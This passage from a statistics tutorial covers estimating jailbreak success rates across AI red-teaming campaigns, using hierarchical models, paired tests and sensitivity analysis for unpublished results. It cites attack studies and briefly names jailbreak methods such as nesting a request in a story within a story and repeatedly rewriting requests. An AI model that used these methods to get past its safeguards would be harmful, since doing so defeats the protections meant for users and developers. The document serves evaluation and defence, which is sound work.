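This 0.3% overstates the evidence for two reasons. First, it treats 1.9% as the exact rate, when that is a rough estimate from seven successes. Averaging over the rates that are plausible given A to C, starting from a flat prior, raises the figure to 0.8%. Second, D was singled out after the results were known. Any of the four campaigns could have been the odd one out, so a rough correction multiplies the figure by four, to about 3%. The check is best treated as a reason to look for differences between D and the other campaigns, not as a formal test.

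The analyst should look for those differences in the records. D's testers may have had less experience, or its goals may have been harder despite coming from the same list. If D attacked an earlier version of the model, it belongs in a comparison. The analyst should check A to C just as carefully, because a fault in their records could explain the gap just as well.

Campaigns can pass this check without sharing a rate. C had only 40 attempts, and the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0.06% to 13%, so C would look compatible with almost any other campaign.

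### Giving each campaign its own rate

If D differs for no obvious reason, the analyst can use a *hierarchical model* instead of choosing between including and excluding it. In this model, each campaign has its own rate, and these rates come from a shared distribution. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes such models as a compromise between analysing each group separately (no pooling) and merging all the data (complete pooling). This compromise is called *partial pooling*.

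A Beta distribution keeps the arithmetic simple. It can be described by its average m and a number M, which is large when campaigns are alike. If m and M are known, the estimate for a campaign with k successes in n attempts is

(M × m + k) / (M + n)

This is the rate the campaign would have had if it had begun with M extra attempts that succeeded at the average rate. Estimates for short campaigns therefore move further towards the average than estimates for long ones, an effect called *shrinkage*. B's and C's stopping rules don't matter here, because each campaign's stopping factor cancels as it does when all campaigns share one rate.

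The standard deviation of the campaigns' true rates is √(m(1 − m)/(M + 1)). The table below shows results for four values of this standard deviation, with m chosen each time to fit the data best. The last column gives the likelihood as a share of its highest value.

| Spread (percentage points) | Average rate | A | B | C | D | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.46 |
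| 0.8 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.00 |
| 3.4 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.56 |

The best-fitting spread in rates across campaigns is about 1.2 percentage points, but a spread of zero fits nearly half as well, as does one almost three times as large. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four rates, one per campaign, and each rate is itself uncertain. More attempts within A to D would make those four rates more precise, but we would need more campaigns to learn how unusual D is.

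The evidence against a common rate also looks weaker here than in the earlier check. The best-fitting spread is only about twice as likely as no spread, because the model doesn't single out D in advance and also has to fit the close similarity of A, B and C.

With so little data, a Bayesian analyst's prior for the spread will largely determine the answer.

### Tester skill and effort

Some of the variation may have a known cause. An analyst can include recorded features of each campaign, called *covariates*, by modelling the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)):

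log-odds for a campaign = a + b × skill + c × effort + remaining difference

Skill might be measured by the testers' years of experience, and effort by the hours they spent on each attempt. The remaining difference between campaigns is still drawn from a shared distribution.

The measures of skill and effort must both come from outside the results. A team's success rate against this model can't serve as its skill score. The total number of attempts is a poor measure of effort in B and C because those campaigns ran until they succeeded. B's 120 attempts may mean only that successes were rare.

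Four campaigns are too few to estimate the effect of even one covariate. If D's testers were novices and the rest were experts, skill would appear to fully explain D's different result, but so would anything else unique to D. Estimating the effect of skill requires a larger dataset or an experiment that assigns testers of different skill levels to the same goals.

### The average rate and the next campaign

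The average rate across campaigns and the rate of a new campaign are different estimands. If the average is 1.4% and the spread is 1.2 points, nine out of ten new campaigns would have true rates between about 0.1% and 3.7%. Running hundreds more campaigns would make the estimate of the average very precise, but it would not narrow this range. If the spread were 3.4 points, the upper end of the range would be about 9%.

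Variation between campaigns also makes a new campaign more likely to find nothing. If every campaign had a rate of exactly 1.4%, the chance that 300 attempts all fail would be 1.5%, but with a spread of 1.2 percentage points it is about 15%. A developer should therefore expect some null results even if the average rate is worrying.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, draws a similar distinction for benchmarks. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they account for the choice of questions. Two models could therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Hierarchical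 statistical models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods but required more assumptions.

NIST also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, their results on the tables were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from one question to another. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) makes a similar separation for AI agents. Red teams need it too, because repeating the same attempt reduces only the uncertainty that comes from inconsistency on that attempt.

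### Hierarchical analyses from 2025 and 2026

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a general framework for hierarchical models and demonstrates it in three use cases. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It got 47% of the coding questions right (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% of the reasoning questions (83–85%). Counting every question equally gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains, much as averaging campaigns A to D stops D's 300 attempts from dominating.

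The prior in that model would be a poor choice for red-team data. It puts most of its weight on spreads that would change the odds of success by less than 20% from one domain to another. The two domains turned out to be 37 percentage points apart, and thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the prior, but seven successful attacks would not be. An analyst who used this prior for A to D would come close to assuming a common rate.

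Luettgau and colleagues also propose calling two models equivalent if one's interval lies inside the other's. By that rule, A and C would be equivalent, since A's interval of 0.3–4.3% lies inside C's, 0.06–13%. But C's interval is wide only because its team made so few attempts. To claim that two rates are equivalent, an analyst should decide in advance the largest difference that would be negligible, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction.

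In another of their demonstrations, which is closer to red teaming, four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. Each model attempted each task about ten times in each setting, for 11,650 results. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary from task to task, predicted the results better than a binomial model. Jailbreak attempts often show the same pattern across goals, so a beta-binomial model is also a good starting point for analyzing red-team results.

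*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up that uses the same software, compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates, which could make two models appear to differ when they don't. The *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole groups of results. On the agent benchmark, its estimate of the effect of reasoning effort was four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the hierarchical model's. AISI also uses a hierarchical model in optstop, to combine results from tasks that stopped after different numbers of runs.

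In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) apply a hierarchical model to attacks. They took the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. One automated attacker used these 45 sets of instructions against five AI models, producing 20,812 usable results.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Whether instructions had examples or definitions depended on the original exercise, so other differences between the exercises may explain part of these gaps.

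The model also estimated how much results varied between groups after allowing for such features. A difference of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 1.31 for target models, 1.24 for kinds of harm and 1.16 for sources of the instructions. The figure for harms is based on only three kinds, so it is at least as uncertain as the spread among campaigns A to D.

Feffer and colleagues compare results across 45 sets of instructions by modeling the differences as covariates and random variation. They still conclude that exercises with different instructions are not comparable, which is a fair warning about raw success rates. An analyst with only two published campaigns has much less information for such a model. The experiment also used the same attacker, search method and judge throughout, so real campaigns probably vary more than these figures suggest.

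### Comparing two systems

A developer who wants to know whether a new system is safer than an old one can often avoid these modelling problems by having the same attackers pursue the same goals on both systems, with the same number of attempts per goal.

Suppose they try 200 goals, and 30 fall on the old system and 20 on the new one. A test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a p-value of 13%. Now suppose that the records show which goals fell:

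| | Fell on the new system | Did not fall on the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Fell on the old system | 18 | 12 |
| Did not fall on the old system | 2 | 168 |

Only the 14 goals that attackers achieved on just one system help to show which system is safer. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each of these goals would be as likely to be achieved on one as on the other, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only 1.3% of the time. This calculation, *McNemar's test*, gives stronger evidence here than an unpaired test because the same goals tend to be easy on both systems, and pairing removes that shared variation.

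*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes unpaired data as uncommon in AI evaluation. Red-team results are often an exception, because separate campaigns seldom share a list of goals. Analysts also sometimes choose unpaired tests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses them and states that they treat prompts as independent. If both systems face the same prompts, an unpaired test usually misses some real differences.

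Unequal response budgets can reverse a comparison between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with DeepInception, which hides the request in a story within a story. On the model Vicuna, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When each could generate at most five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal. Attacks with equal response budgets can still differ in effort, because some use far more computation per response.

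Because attackers learn, a randomly chosen half of them should start with one system and the rest with the other. The organisers of the o1-preview campaign similarly randomised the order of their tests. A statistical model could instead adjust for attackers' experience, but only if that experience was recorded and the model describes its effect correctly. Randomising the order also balances unrecorded differences.

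### Testing the assumptions about missing data

Some unknowns remain, such as how many attempts the teams never logged and how many campaigns they never published. A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation under a range of assumptions about these unknowns.

Suppose that teams always publish campaigns with a success but only sometimes publish null results. If they publish half of them, D implies on average one more null campaign that nobody reported. If they publish one in six, it implies five more. Suppose also that each of these had 300 failed attempts, as D did, and that every team made some failed attempts before it began logging. The share of all attempts that succeeded would then be:

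| Unlogged failures per campaign | All null results published | Half published | One in six published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06% | 0.73% | 0.32% |
| 50 | 0.81% | 0.58% | 0.27% |
| 100 | 0.66% | 0.48% | 0.23% |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost five. If the attempts are independent, the 95% upper limit is about 2% in the top left cell and no higher in the others, because extra failed attempts can only lower it. The lower limit is 0.5% in the top left cell but below 0.4% in all the others, so anyone who claims that the rate is above 0.4% is assuming that the records are complete.

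The reporting rule would matter far less if all campaigns shared one rate. At 1%, a team that makes 200 or 300 attempts usually finds something, so there would be few null results to leave unpublished. Even if teams published only one null result in six, dividing by the chance of publication would lower the estimate only from 1.06% to 1.00%. The table instead treats D as one of a group of campaigns that found nothing. An analyst who doubts the common rate has more reason to worry about unpublished campaigns.

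The same approach works for the spread between campaigns, the judge's error rates and the prior. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds it into the model with imprecise probabilities, which allow a range of values where an ordinary analysis needs a single one.

The analyst should also consider whether successes are missing, because a developer might publish reassuring campaigns and keep damaging ones private. If it had withheld one campaign with the same results as B, including that campaign would bring the total to 10 successes in 780 attempts and raise the rate from 1.06% to 1.28%.
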